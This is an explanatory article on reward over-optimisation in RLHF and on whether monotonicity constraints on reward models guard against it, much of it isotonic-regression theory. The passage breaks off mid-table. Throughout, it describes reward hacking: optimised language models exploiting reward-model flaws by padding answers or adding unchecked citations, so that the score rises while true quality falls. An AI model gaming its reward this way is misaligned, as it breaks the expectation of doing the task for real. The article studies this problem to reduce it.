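# Monotonicity-constrained reward models and reward over-optimisation

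## Reward models, over-optimisation and the monotonicity constraint

A reward model is a learned function that gives an AI system's output a numerical score, which is meant to predict how highly people would rate that output. Developers of language models build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, whereas a trained function can score millions of answers. They use the scores to train the language model, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

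The prediction is never perfect, and hard training against it brings out the errors. Past a certain point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is over-optimisation, and one proposed guard against it is a monotonicity constraint. The designer picks some measurable features that ought to count in an answer's favour, such as factual correctness, and builds the reward model so that the score never falls when one of these features rises and the others stay fixed. (The word has a separate use in the field. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) it concerns what happens to an answer's score or probability when the training data gain new comparisons in its favour.)

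### Fitting and using a reward model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Write x for an answer together with its prompt, and r(x) for its score. The probability that a person prefers answer x₁ to answer x₂ is then

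P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))]

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means choosing the function r that makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, because adding ten to every score leaves each prediction unchanged.

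The reward function is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. In the simplest version, the network turns the answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Fitting only these weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists, but in practice developers train the whole network together.

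There are two common ways to use the result. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model at all. Reinforcement learning does change it, by adjusting its weights to maximise

average r(x) − τ · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from the original model's. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The constant τ sets how strong the penalty is. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may drift far from the original and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

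KL divergence is also a convenient measure of optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for a hundred samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this is an upper bound rather than the exact divergence.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing the whole over-optimisation curve with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, preferring whichever answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3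 family against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the data:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. At d = 3, or some 22,000 samples, the gold score drops to 0.75, the same as with about six samples. The reinforcement-learning curve has its own fitted α and β and peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

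Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to 60,000.

One question in their data asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers from the language model was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the reward model and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of a hundred was a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the reward model and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored slightly higher than the sponge on the gold model. The smooth curve therefore appears only when one averages over many questions.

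Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, since at any given KL divergence from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, limiting how far the language model moves from the original does not improve the reward it is trained on, which is a reason to look at how the reward model itself is built.

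These experiments cannot measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people actually want, because the gold model is used in place of human judgment. The same limit applies to any study that uses this design.

### When the curve has a single peak

The 2022 curves are fits to data. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about the shapes such curves can take. They replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the answers the language model would give, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner of a best-of-n draw then has percentile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The theorem states that expected true quality changes direction at most once as n increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

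The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of true quality, and this is too strong. Suppose that true quality at percentile u is u − u⁵ + 0.2u⁵⁰. Averaging over the best-of-n density gives

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 5) + 0.2n/(n + 50)

which rises until n = 2, falls until n is about 70, and then rises again. The proof goes wrong because it counts the sign changes of a function that itself varies with n, and the classical result on which it relies needs a fixed one.

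*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best-of-n curve, which plots average true quality against the number of samples, can have no more turning points than a plot of true quality against the percentile of the score. So if true quality has one peak as the percentile rises, the best-of-n curve has at most one. If true quality never falls as the percentile rises, drawing more samples never lowers it on average.

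That last condition is a monotonicity condition requiring true quality to rise with the score. The monotonicity constraint that designers impose instead makes the score rise with certain features. A reward model can satisfy this constraint without meeting the condition, which accounts for most of the difficulty in using the constraint to guard against over-optimisation.

A reward model can fail the condition even when it is right on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through the case of questions with right and wrong answers whose scores follow bell curves. Let the right answers have the higher mean score and the wrong answers the wider spread. A few samples then favour the right answers, but among many samples the highest score of all tends to belong to a wrong one. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one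 at roughly

n = exp[(difference in means)² / 2(difference in spreads)²]

When the means are one point apart, the crossover comes at about 23 samples if the spreads differ by 0.4, and at about 260 if they differ by 0.3. The formula gives the crossover rather than the exact best n, but it shows how strongly the safe number of samples depends on the spread of the errors.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

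Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it, as a basketball team would if it drafted players on height alone (the example is from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
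- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person optimising intervenes on the measure in a way that cuts its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure.

Regressional failure alone need not make true quality fall. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn in their curves, and most of the β term, to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better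 without limit. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Rewarding length can also lead to causal failure, if informative answers happen to be long but padding adds no information. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failure, because they judged their models too weak for it.

### Extractor and aggregator

To see where a monotonicity constraint acts, it helps to split the reward model into two steps:

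r(x) = g(f(x))

The feature extractor f turns the answer into a list of proxy features, which are measured properties that stand in for parts of the answer's quality. The extractor may be a neural network or an AI judge that grades the answer on several criteria. The aggregator g combines the features into one score. It is monotone if raising any one feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score. A weighted sum is monotone exactly when no weight is negative.

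For example, the extractor might rate the correctness of an answer to a factual question from 0 to 10, count its citations, and measure its length in hundreds of words. The aggregator then computes 2 × correctness + citations + 0.5 × length. A good answer with correctness 8, three citations and 400 words scores 16 + 3 + 2 = 21. A poor answer with correctness 4, twelve citations and 1,000 words scores higher, at 8 + 12 + 5 = 25.

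This result is consistent with monotonicity. The constraint only determines the ranking when one answer dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every proxy feature and better on at least one. Here each answer is better on at least one feature, so the constraint allows either ranking. It does rule out a flexible aggregator whose score dips between correctness 8 and 9, perhaps because the training data held few such answers. Without the constraint, optimisation could exploit that dip by making answers less correct.

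The constraint also fixes the direction of each feature in advance, and that direction can be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a toy problem with eight possible actions and six features. Three features have a weight of 1.0 in both the reward model and the true reward. The other three have a weight of 0.4 in the reward model but −0.1 in the true reward. The reward model ranks two actions that use only these last three features highest, although their true value is negative. A monotonicity constraint would not correct this failure, because every weight in the reward model is positive and the model is therefore already monotone.

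### Three places for the constraint

A designer can put the constraint after the score, inside the aggregator, or around the whole path from text to score.

In the first case the designer computes r(x) as usual and passes it through an increasing function, perhaps one fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the monotone curve closest to the data. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n selection depends only on ranks, so any strictly increasing rescaling picks the same winner, and the overcited answer still beats the correct one. Rescaling can affect reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters as well as the order. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a bounded rescaling to limit the gain from very high scores. Its justification is that the reward model's preference score followed the verdicts of a separate AI judge less closely above about 0.8.

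Most proposals constrain the aggregator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this with learned features, while rubric rewards add up points for the criteria an answer meets. The monotonicity guarantee applies to the features as the extractor reports them. If the extractor counts citations without checking them, ten irrelevant citations add ten points to an answer's score, and the constraint prevents the aggregator from penalising them.

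Constraining the whole map would, in principle, close this gap. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), which deals with scores that accumulate over time, gives the basic argument: if the features never fall when the underlying inputs rise, and the aggregator never falls when the features rise, then the score never falls when the inputs rise. The first condition is hard to meet for text. It requires an extractor whose correctness feature rises whenever an answer really becomes more correct, and ordinary language models don't guarantee this. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) shows the same problem with a much simpler property. It considers a model that must choose a word such as "few" or "most" for a given proportion, and proves that a standard output layer can choose the word for the larger quantity when given the smaller proportion.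 The proof relies on the fact that nothing in a Transformer, the network design behind current language models, forces its internal features to rise with the proportion. A monotone aggregator on top of such features would have the same problem.

The nearest attempt for language models is *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026), which enforces monotonicity in selected parts of a Transformer and reports gains in robustness. Networks with non-negative weights and monotone activation functions can approximate any monotone function. But constraining selected parts of a network does not make the whole map from text to score monotone, and it is not obvious which ordering of texts the map should preserve.

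In practice, the constraint is nearly always applied to the aggregator, and how this affects gaming is an open question. Gaming here means raising the score without raising true quality, whether or not this is intended. If most gaming exploits dips and reversals in the aggregator, removing them should delay or raise the peak in the gold score. If it mostly works through citations that nobody checks, through trading correctness for length, or through features whose relationship to quality reverses at extreme values, then the constraint moves the gaming to another part of the reward model, and the gold score may turn down as early as before.

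## Statistical theory for one feature

With one proxy feature, a monotone aggregator is a curve that never falls. Statisticians have fitted curves under this constraint since the 1950s. Their results describe a favourable case for the constraint, because there is only one feature to get right and nobody is optimising against the fitted curve.

Suppose that people have rated n answers. (In this section n counts rated answers, not the draws in best-of-n.) Put the answers in order of the feature, from lowest to highest, and write

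yᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the rating of answer i, θᵢ is the average true quality of answers with that feature value, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The error figures below therefore apply to graded ratings, such as marks out of ten, and only by analogy to the pairwise choices behind most reward models.

### Fitting a rising curve

Isotonic regression, also called the isotonic least-squares estimator, picks the fitted values θ̂₁ ≤ θ̂₂ ≤ … ≤ θ̂ₙ that minimise the sum of (yᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)². There is always exactly one such sequence. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, a review of the field, emphasise that the method has no tuning parameter, whereas most flexible ways of fitting a curve need someone to set a bandwidth or a penalty. It also has an explicit solution, the min-max formula:

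θ̂ⱼ = min over v ≥ j of [ max over u ≤ j of average(yᵤ, …, yᵥ) ]

Each fitted value is thus the average of a run of neighbouring ratings, and the formula determines which run.

In practice, programs use the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the ratings from left to right and starts a new block for each one. Whenever a block's average is lower than that of the block before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it keeps merging backwards until the averages no longer fall. For example, the ratings 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 become 1, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, because the last four end up in one block.

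- The 1, 3 and 4 already rise, so they stay separate.
- The 2 is lower than the 4. Merging them gives a block with average 3, which equals the 3 before it, so no further merging is needed.
- The 0 is lower than that block's average. Merging 4, 2 and 0 gives an average of 2, which is now lower than the 3 before it. Merging again gives (3 + 4 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.25.
- The first rating, 1, is lower than 2.25, so the algorithm stops.

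The fit is 1, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25. The min-max formula gives the same result. For the third answer, the highest averages among runs that include it and end at the third, fourth and fifth positions are 4, 3 and 2.25, and the smallest of these is 2.25.

Whether this is a good fit depends on where the ratings came from. If true quality levels off after the first answer and the rest is noise, pooling has removed a false peak and a false decline. But if the ratings are exact and the feature is length, with the first answer too short, the third about right and the fifth mostly padding, the fit has turned a rise and fall into a plateau. It underrates the best answer by 1.75 points and overrates the worst by 2.25. A language model trained against this curve could pad an answer from the third length to the fifth and lose four points of true quality with no change in reward. An unconstrained fit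 to the same five ratings would have penalised the padding.

### The worst-case rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the average of (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)² over the n answers, in expectation over the noise. Write V for the total rise θₙ − θ₁. If the true sequence never falls, then

average squared error ≤ C(σ²V/n)^(2/3) + Cσ² log(en)/n

where C is a fixed constant, log is the natural logarithm and e is its base. Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, quotes 12.3 as an upper limit for the constant. When V stays bounded as n grows, the first term dominates and the error shrinks like n^(−2/3). The noise must be independent from answer to answer, with the same finite variance throughout, but it need not be normal, and the true curve need not be smooth or even continuous.

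A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Divide the range of true quality into m equal bands and replace each θᵢ by the midpoint of its band. No value moves by more than V/2m, a step that Bellec and Tsybakov (2015), in *Sharp oracle bounds for monotone and convex regression through aggregation*, use in their own proof, so the squared bias is at most V²/4m². Estimating m averages from n ratings adds a variance of σ²m/n. The total is smallest when

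m = (nV²/2σ²)^(1/3)

and both terms are then proportional to (σ²V/n)^(2/3). With V = σ = 1 and 10,000 ratings, this means 17 bands and an error of about 0.0026. Isotonic regression gets no such bands in advance, but it has a similar effect, since it pools long runs where the curve is nearly flat and short ones where it is steep.

This is also the minimax rate, meaning no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. According to Guntuboyina and Sen, this holds when V is between roughly σ/√n and σn. Isotonic regression does not need V as an input to achieve this rate. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many ratings, compared with twice as many when fitting a straight line to a relationship that is truly linear.

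Takatsu, Zhang and Kuchibhotla (2023) note in *From Isotonic to Lipschitz Regression* that the minimax rate for monotone functions is the same as for functions with one derivative. With one feature, knowing that quality never falls therefore speeds up learning about as much as knowing that it does not change too steeply. The earlier work they review mostly assumes fixed feature values and equally noisy ratings, but real raters disagree about some answers more than others. Takatsu and colleagues allow for unequal noise and random feature values, and one version of their method reaches the isotonic rate when the noise has only a finite variance.

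### Faster rates for flat pieces

True quality may have a simpler shape than the worst case. If an answer gains from each of its first three citations and nothing from any more, quality as a function of the citation count has four flat pieces, for zero, one, two, and three or more. Isotonic regression has a lower error guarantee for such a function than for the worst case, and the guarantee is called adaptive because the method doesn't require the shape to be specified in advance.

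The simplest case is a truth that is completely flat. Take two ratings with normal noise of variance 1. Half the time the second rating is higher than the first, so the fit keeps both, with an expected total squared error of 2. In the other half, the fit replaces both by their mean, which has variance ½, so the two errors add up to 1. The overall expectation is 1.5, or 1 + ½. For n ratings Bellec gives the exact total:

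expected total squared error = σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = σ²Hₙ

The sum Hₙ is the n-th harmonic number. It arises because, with a flat truth and normal noise, the total error equals σ² times the expected number of separate blocks in the fit. Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2015), in *On Risk Bounds in Isotonic and Other Shape Restricted Regression Problems*, derive this link between error and block count from Stein's lemma, an identity for normal variables. For 1,000 ratings the total is about 7.5σ², whereas using the raw ratings as the fit would give 1,000σ². Someone who knew that the truth was flat would take the mean of all the ratings and have a total error of just σ². (Guntuboyina and Sen print σ²Hₙ as the average error, but it is the total. The average at n = 1,000 is 0.0075σ².)

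Now let the truth have m flat pieces, of lengths n₁, …, nₘ. Bellec shows that the expected total error is at most what separate fits to the pieces would give, σ²(Hₙ₁ + … + Hₙₘ). Each harmonic number is at most log(e × length), and the sum of these logarithms is largest when all pieces have the same length. This gives the adaptive bound

average squared error ≤ (σ²m/n) log(en/m)

The bound in this form requires normal noise. Guntuboyina and Sen prove it with an extra factor of 4 for any independent, identically distributed noise with finite variance. Bellec's constant of 1 is the best possible for isotonic regression, because the error nearly reaches the bound when the true function is constant.

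The improvement becomes noticeable only with a lot of data. If the true function has a single step of height 1 in the middle, and σ = 1, the adaptive bound at 10,000 ratings is 0.0019, only slightly below the 0.0022 that n^(−2/3) gives without its constant. At a million ratings, the adaptive bound is 0.000028, compared with 0.0001 for n^(−2/3).

The error can still shrink like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the truth is only approximately piecewise constant. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a sequence whose jumps have heights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, at arbitrary places. It can have many pieces, but a sequence with only the largest jumps is very close to it. They also show that near a steadily rising truth, or near one with well-separated flat pieces of similar length, no estimator can beat isotonic regression by more than a logarithmic factor.

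All these figures are averages over the rated answers. The errors are larger at the ends of flat pieces, including the top of the range, where a reward model's errors matter most.

### The log log rate

For truths with m flat pieces, isotonic regression is close to the best possible method but does not quite match it. Gao, Han and Zhang (2018), in *On Estimation of Isotonic Piecewise Constant Signals*, found the exact minimax rate. For m ≥ 2 it is

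(σ²m/n) log log(16n/m)

up to a constant. They also prove that ordinary isotonic regression cannot achieve it, because for some truths its error really is of order (σ²m/n) log(en/m). The method that does achieve it, reduced isotonic regression, finds the best rising fit with at most m pieces. A further version adds a penalty for each piece and so chooses m from the data. With two pieces and 10,000 ratings, log(en/m) is 9.5 and log log(16n/m) is 2.4, though the unknown constants make the ratio only a rough guide.

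The difference comes from how freely the blocks can vary. When both ends of a block are free, there are so many possible blocks that some will have unusually high or low average noise, and searching among them introduces a factor of log n. Under monotonicity, a fitted block inside a flat stretch of the true function has error no larger than that of a block that begins where the stretch begins, or of one that ends where it ends. Only one end is then free, so by the law of the iterated logarithm the largest error grows only like log log n.

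No method can avoid this smaller factor. The true function could have a single step that raises only the last half of the answers, or the last quarter, or the last eighth, and so on. This gives about log₂ n possible functions, and their step heights can be chosen so that the data are barely enough to tell them apart. Having to distinguish between M possibilities introduces a factor of about log M, which is about log log n here because M is about log n.

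Shen, Han and Han (2020), in *On a phase transition in general order spline regression*, extend the result to curves made of polynomial pieces. Without a shape constraint, the log log rate holds for curves made of two flat pieces but fails for three, because three pieces can form an isolated bump in about n places. For continuous curves made of straight pieces, the rate holds for up to three pieces but fails at four, which are enough to form a tent between two flat stretches. Requiring the flat-piece curves to be monotone rules out the bump, and requiring the straight-piece curves to be convex rules out the tent, so in both cases the log log rate holds for any number of pieces.

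The same upper bound holds for constraints of every higher order, but it applies to least-squares fits limited to m pieces, not to fits that obey the shape constraint alone. Shen and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for monotone and convex curves, and their construction also covers the next order. For orders above that, they prove only that a factor of log log(16n) is unavoidable.

Ruling out isolated bumps in a reward curve removes an opportunity for gaming, as ruling out dips does, if the bumps are noise.

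### Diminishing returns and higher orders

Monotonicity restricts only the direction of a curve. A designer may also believe that a feature has diminishing returns, so that the tenth citation adds less than the second. In one of the earliest uses of shape-constrained regression, the economist Clifford Hildreth fitted production functions in the 1950s, assuming that returns do not increase. Production functions relate a farm's or factory's inputs to its output.

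In *Estimation of a K-Monotone Density, Part 1*, Balabdaoui and Wellner define the general notion, k-monotonicity, for a decreasing function s on the positive numbers. For k = 1, s must be non-negative and never rise. For k ≥ 2, s must be non-negative, and (−1)^j times its derivative of order j must be convex and never rise for every j from 0 to k − 2, where order 0 is s itself. If s has k derivatives, this means that the signs alternate: s ≥ 0, s′ ≤ 0, s″ ≥ 0, and so on up to order k.

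To apply the definition to a rising reward, let B be the reward's ceiling and let s(z) = B − g(z) be its shortfall from the ceiling when the feature has value z. The reward g is k-monotone if its shortfall is. With enough derivatives the conditions become

g ≤ B, g′ ≥ 0, g″ ≤ 0, g‴ ≥ 0, …

up to order k. For k = 1 the reward rises, for k = 2 it has diminishing returns, and for k = 3 the returns also diminish at a slowing pace. A reward of one point per citation up to three, and nothing after that, satisfies k = 2 but not k = 3, because its slope drops abruptly. The reward 1 − exp(−z) satisfies the conditions for every k.

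A 1956 theorem of R. E. Williamson, which Balabdaoui and Wellner use, shows what all such rewards are made of. Apart from a constant, every bounded k-monotone reward is a mixture, with non-negative weights, of curves of the form

1 − (1 − z/y)^(k−1) for z < y, and 1 for z ≥ y

with different saturation points y. For k = 1 these are steps. For k = 2 they are ramps that rise in a straight line to y and then stay flat, and for k = 3 they are parabolas that level off smoothly at y. Someone building an aggregator can therefore enforce k-monotonicity by adding up such curves with non-negative weights.

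The regression literature uses a looser definition. Guntuboyina and Sen call a function k-monotone if its derivative of order k − 1 is monotone. For k = 2 this means convex, whether or not the function rises or falls throughout. Reversing the sign gives concave functions, which may rise and then fall. The ratings 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 are concave because their successive steps (2, 1, −2, −2) never increase. Concave regression would fit them exactly, whereas isotonic regression would flatten the last four into a plateau. A designer who believes in diminishing returns but is unsure whether a feature can be overdone might do better to impose concavity without monotonicity.

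Higher orders should allow faster learning, with a squared error of order n^(−2k/(2k+1)). The table gives this error for 10,000 observations, ignoring constants. It separates regression from density estimation, which uses no ratings and estimates how common each value of a measured quantity is.

| Order k | Rate | At n = 10,000 | Density at one point | Regression, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
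| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0022 | proved | proved |
| 2 | n^(−4/5) | 0.00063 | proved | proved for evenly spaced feature values |
| 3 | n^(−6/7) | 0.00037 | lower bound proved; upper bound rests on a conjecture | extrapolated from k = 1 and 2 |

Balabdaoui and Wellner give the density rates as n^(−k/(2k+1)) for the error itself, so the table shows their squares. They prove that no estimator can converge faster at a point where the k-th derivative is not zero. For k > 2, their argument that the standard estimators reach this rate depends on an unproved conjecture about how closely certain smooth curves can follow a function. Fuchang Gao and Jon Wellner studied the error over the whole density in 2009. *Likelihood-based Spacings Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Univariate Shape-constrained Densities* (2022) recounts that they bounded the entropy of k-monotone densities, which measures how many different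 curves a class contains at a given resolution. Their bound covers densities that stay below a fixed height on a fixed interval, and without such limits the entropy is infinite.

For regression, Guntuboyina and Sen state rates only for k = 1 and k = 2, and the k = 2 rate assumes normal noise. If the table's figures are right, a fit that assumes only monotonicity (k = 1) would need about 63,000 ratings to match the accuracy that a fit that also assumes diminishing returns (k = 2) reaches with 10,000. Moving to k = 3 would reduce the error by a further factor of only 1.7.

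Even the gain at k = 2 depends on how the feature values are spaced. Bellec constructs spacings for which no estimator of a convex regression function converges faster than n^(−2/3). A strictly increasing sequence lies on a convex curve if the gaps between feature values shrink fast enough, so knowing that the curve is convex then adds almost nothing. For a reward with diminishing returns, the problem arises instead when the gaps grow geometrically, as between answers of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words. Bellec advises avoiding such spacings when one can choose the design, but a reward model's training data usually contain whatever answers the language model produced.

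Each further order of constraint also rules out more possible true functions. Requiring diminishing returns, for example, excludes threshold effects, such as a proof that is worth little until its last gap is closed.

### When the truth is not monotone

So far the true curve has never fallen. Bellec's main theorem drops this assumption. For any true sequence θ, with normal noise,

average squared error ≤ min over non-decreasing u of [ (1/n) Σ(uᵢ − θᵢ)² + (σ²m(u)/n) log(en/m(u)) ]

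where m(u) is the number of flat pieces in u. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because it compares the estimator with an imaginary rival that knows the best monotone approximation and where its pieces lie. The first term is the squared distance from the truth to that approximation, and the second is the cost of estimating it from noisy ratings.

The second term shrinks as ratings accumulate and the first does not. Let π be the non-decreasing sequence closest to the truth. The fit is itself non-decreasing, so its average squared error can never be smaller than that of π. Bellec also shows that

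(squared distance from fit to π) ≤ (squared distance from fit to truth) − (squared distance from π to truth)

Together with the oracle inequality, this means the fit converges to π. This step needs the coefficient of the inequality's first term to be exactly 1, and some earlier inequalities had 4 or 6. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove convergence to π, and describe isotonic regression as really estimating this projection of the truth.

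In the padding example, suppose n answers are ordered by length, and true quality is 1 for the first fifth, 3 for the second, and then 4, 2 and 0. The closest non-decreasing sequence is 1 for the first fifth and 2.25 for the rest, which leaves an average squared error of (0.75² + 1.75² + 0.25² + 2.25²)/5 = 1.75. With σ = 1, the expected error of the fit is between 1.75 and 1.765 for 1,000 ratings, and between 1.75 and 1.7503 for 100,000. The extra ratings make the fitted curve more precise, but it still does not penalise padding.

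If quality falls over the feature's whole range, the closest non-decreasing sequence is a constant, as Chatterjee and colleagues prove, and the fit approaches it quickly, with an error of order σ² log(en)/n. If the designer gets a feature's direction backwards, the feature therefore ends up with almost no influence on the score, which is a mild failure. In the previous section's toy problem, the reward model gave positive weight to three features that lowered true quality. That could not have happened with plentiful ratings of answers that differed in only one of those features, because the fitted curve would have been nearly flat.

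The same reasoning offers less protection against the causal form of Goodhart's law. In ordinary data, θᵢ is an average over the answers that happen to have a given feature value. If careful writers cite more sources, θᵢ rises with the number of citations even when adding a citation does not improve an answer. Isotonic regression then converges to a rising curve at the guaranteed rate, and training rewards useless citations even when there is no statistical error.

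Methods that leave the direction open avoid the permanent bias. Bellec and Tsybakov study a weighted average of the fits for every possible placement of jumps, upward or downward. Its error bound has the same form as that of isotonic regression, up to a constant, but the minimum runs over all sequences, so the bound is no larger for five flat pieces that rise and fall than for five that only rise. The number of placements doubles with each extra rating, which makes this estimator impractical to compute. Shen and colleagues point out that dynamic programming can efficiently find the best fit with a limited number of flat pieces, again without fixing a direction. For three or more pieces, such a fit attains the rate m log(en/m)/n. Leaving out monotonicity therefore replaces an iterated logarithm in the rate with a logarithm, a small difference compared with a bias of 1.75.

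Takatsu and colleagues offer a compromise based on the fact that any function whose slope never exceeds L in size becomes non-decreasing once Lx is added to it. Their method adds Lx to the ratings, runs isotonic regression, and subtracts Lx again. With L = 2 and lengths numbered 1 to 5, the ratings 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 become 3, 7, 10, 10, 10. Isotonic regression leaves these unchanged because they never fall, and subtracting 2x recovers the original ratings, including the decline. The method chooses L by fitting curves with different values of L on half the data and comparing their prediction errors on the other half. It can detect a decline only if the data include enough answers past the peak, and when it does, the designer gives up the guarantee that more of the feature never lowers the score.

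## Statistical theory for several features

A single proxy feature ranks all answers, but several features can leave some pairs unranked, because one answer may be more correct while the other has more citations. The monotonicity constraint then orders fewer pairs, which makes a monotone aggregator much harder to learn from ratings.

### Which pairs the constraint orders

Suppose each answer has d proxy features, with values x = (x₁, …, x_d). A feature vector x lies below a vector z if xⱼ ≤ zⱼ for every feature j. This is a partial order, so some pairs of vectors are not ordered. Two answers are comparable if one's vector lies below the other's, and monotonicity restricts only the scores of comparable answers. The good answer and the overcited answer from the first section are incomparable.

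Comparable pairs become rare quickly as features are added. Take two answers whose features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On each feature, the first answer is higher with probability ½, so it is higher on all d features with probability 2^(−d). The same goes for the second answer, which gives

probability that the two are comparable = 2 · 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d)

This is 1/2 for two features, 1/16 for five and 1/512, or about 0.2%, for ten.

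The formula holds for any continuous distribution with independent features. Features that tend to rise together, such as correctness and clarity, make comparable pairs more common, and features that trade off, such as completeness and brevity, make them rarer. Yes/no criteria also make comparable pairs more common, because they produce ties, and a tie on one criterion doesn't prevent one answer from dominating the other. With ten independent criteria that each answer meets half the time, one answer dominates the other with probability 2[(3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰], about 11%.

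In best-of-n sampling, the effect of the monotonicity constraint depends on how many of the drawn answers are undominated. Any undominated answer scores highest under some monotone aggregator, such as one that gives 1 to answers at least as high on every feature and 0 to all others. Among a hundred answers with independent continuous features, the expected number of undominated answers is about 5 for two features, 44 for five and 94 for ten. With ten features, the constraint therefore excludes only about six of the hundred answers, and the choice among the rest depends on what the aggregator learned from the ratings.

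A designer who does not know a feature's direction can leave that feature unconstrained. Two answers are then comparable only if they have exactly the same value of it, which almost never happens with a continuous measurement. If no two answers share a value, a least-squares fit under this constraint alone reproduces every rating, noise included. *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (Kwon and Kwon, 2020) proves a related result about confidence intervals for true quality at one point. If quality is monotone in only some features, an interval that is valid for every such quality function has infinite expected length at almost every set of feature values. Limiting how sharply quality can change along the unconstrained features makes finite intervals possible. In the paper's simulation with three features, 20,000 observations and constant true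 quality, imposing monotonicity on two features made the interval 14% shorter than one built for the roughest functions allowed, and imposing it on all three made it 52% shorter.

### Learning rates

Isotonic regression extends to several features by requiring the fitted values to respect the order of every comparable pair. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyses its accuracy for features on an evenly spaced grid, with true quality between −1 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1. For two or more features, the worst-case average squared error shrinks like n^(−1/d), up to powers of log n, and no other method has a better exponent. If true quality is constant on each of k boxes (sets of answers whose features all lie within given ranges), the error shrinks like (k/n)^(2/d), again up to powers of log n. Han and colleagues prove that isotonic regression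 cannot do better than n^(−2/d) even when true quality is the same for every answer. The same exponents hold for randomly drawn features if their density is bounded above and away from zero.

The table shows these rates at 10,000 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Features d | Comparable pairs | Worst case, n^(−1/d) | Flat truth, n^(−2/d) | Extra data to halve the worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
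| 2 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 times |
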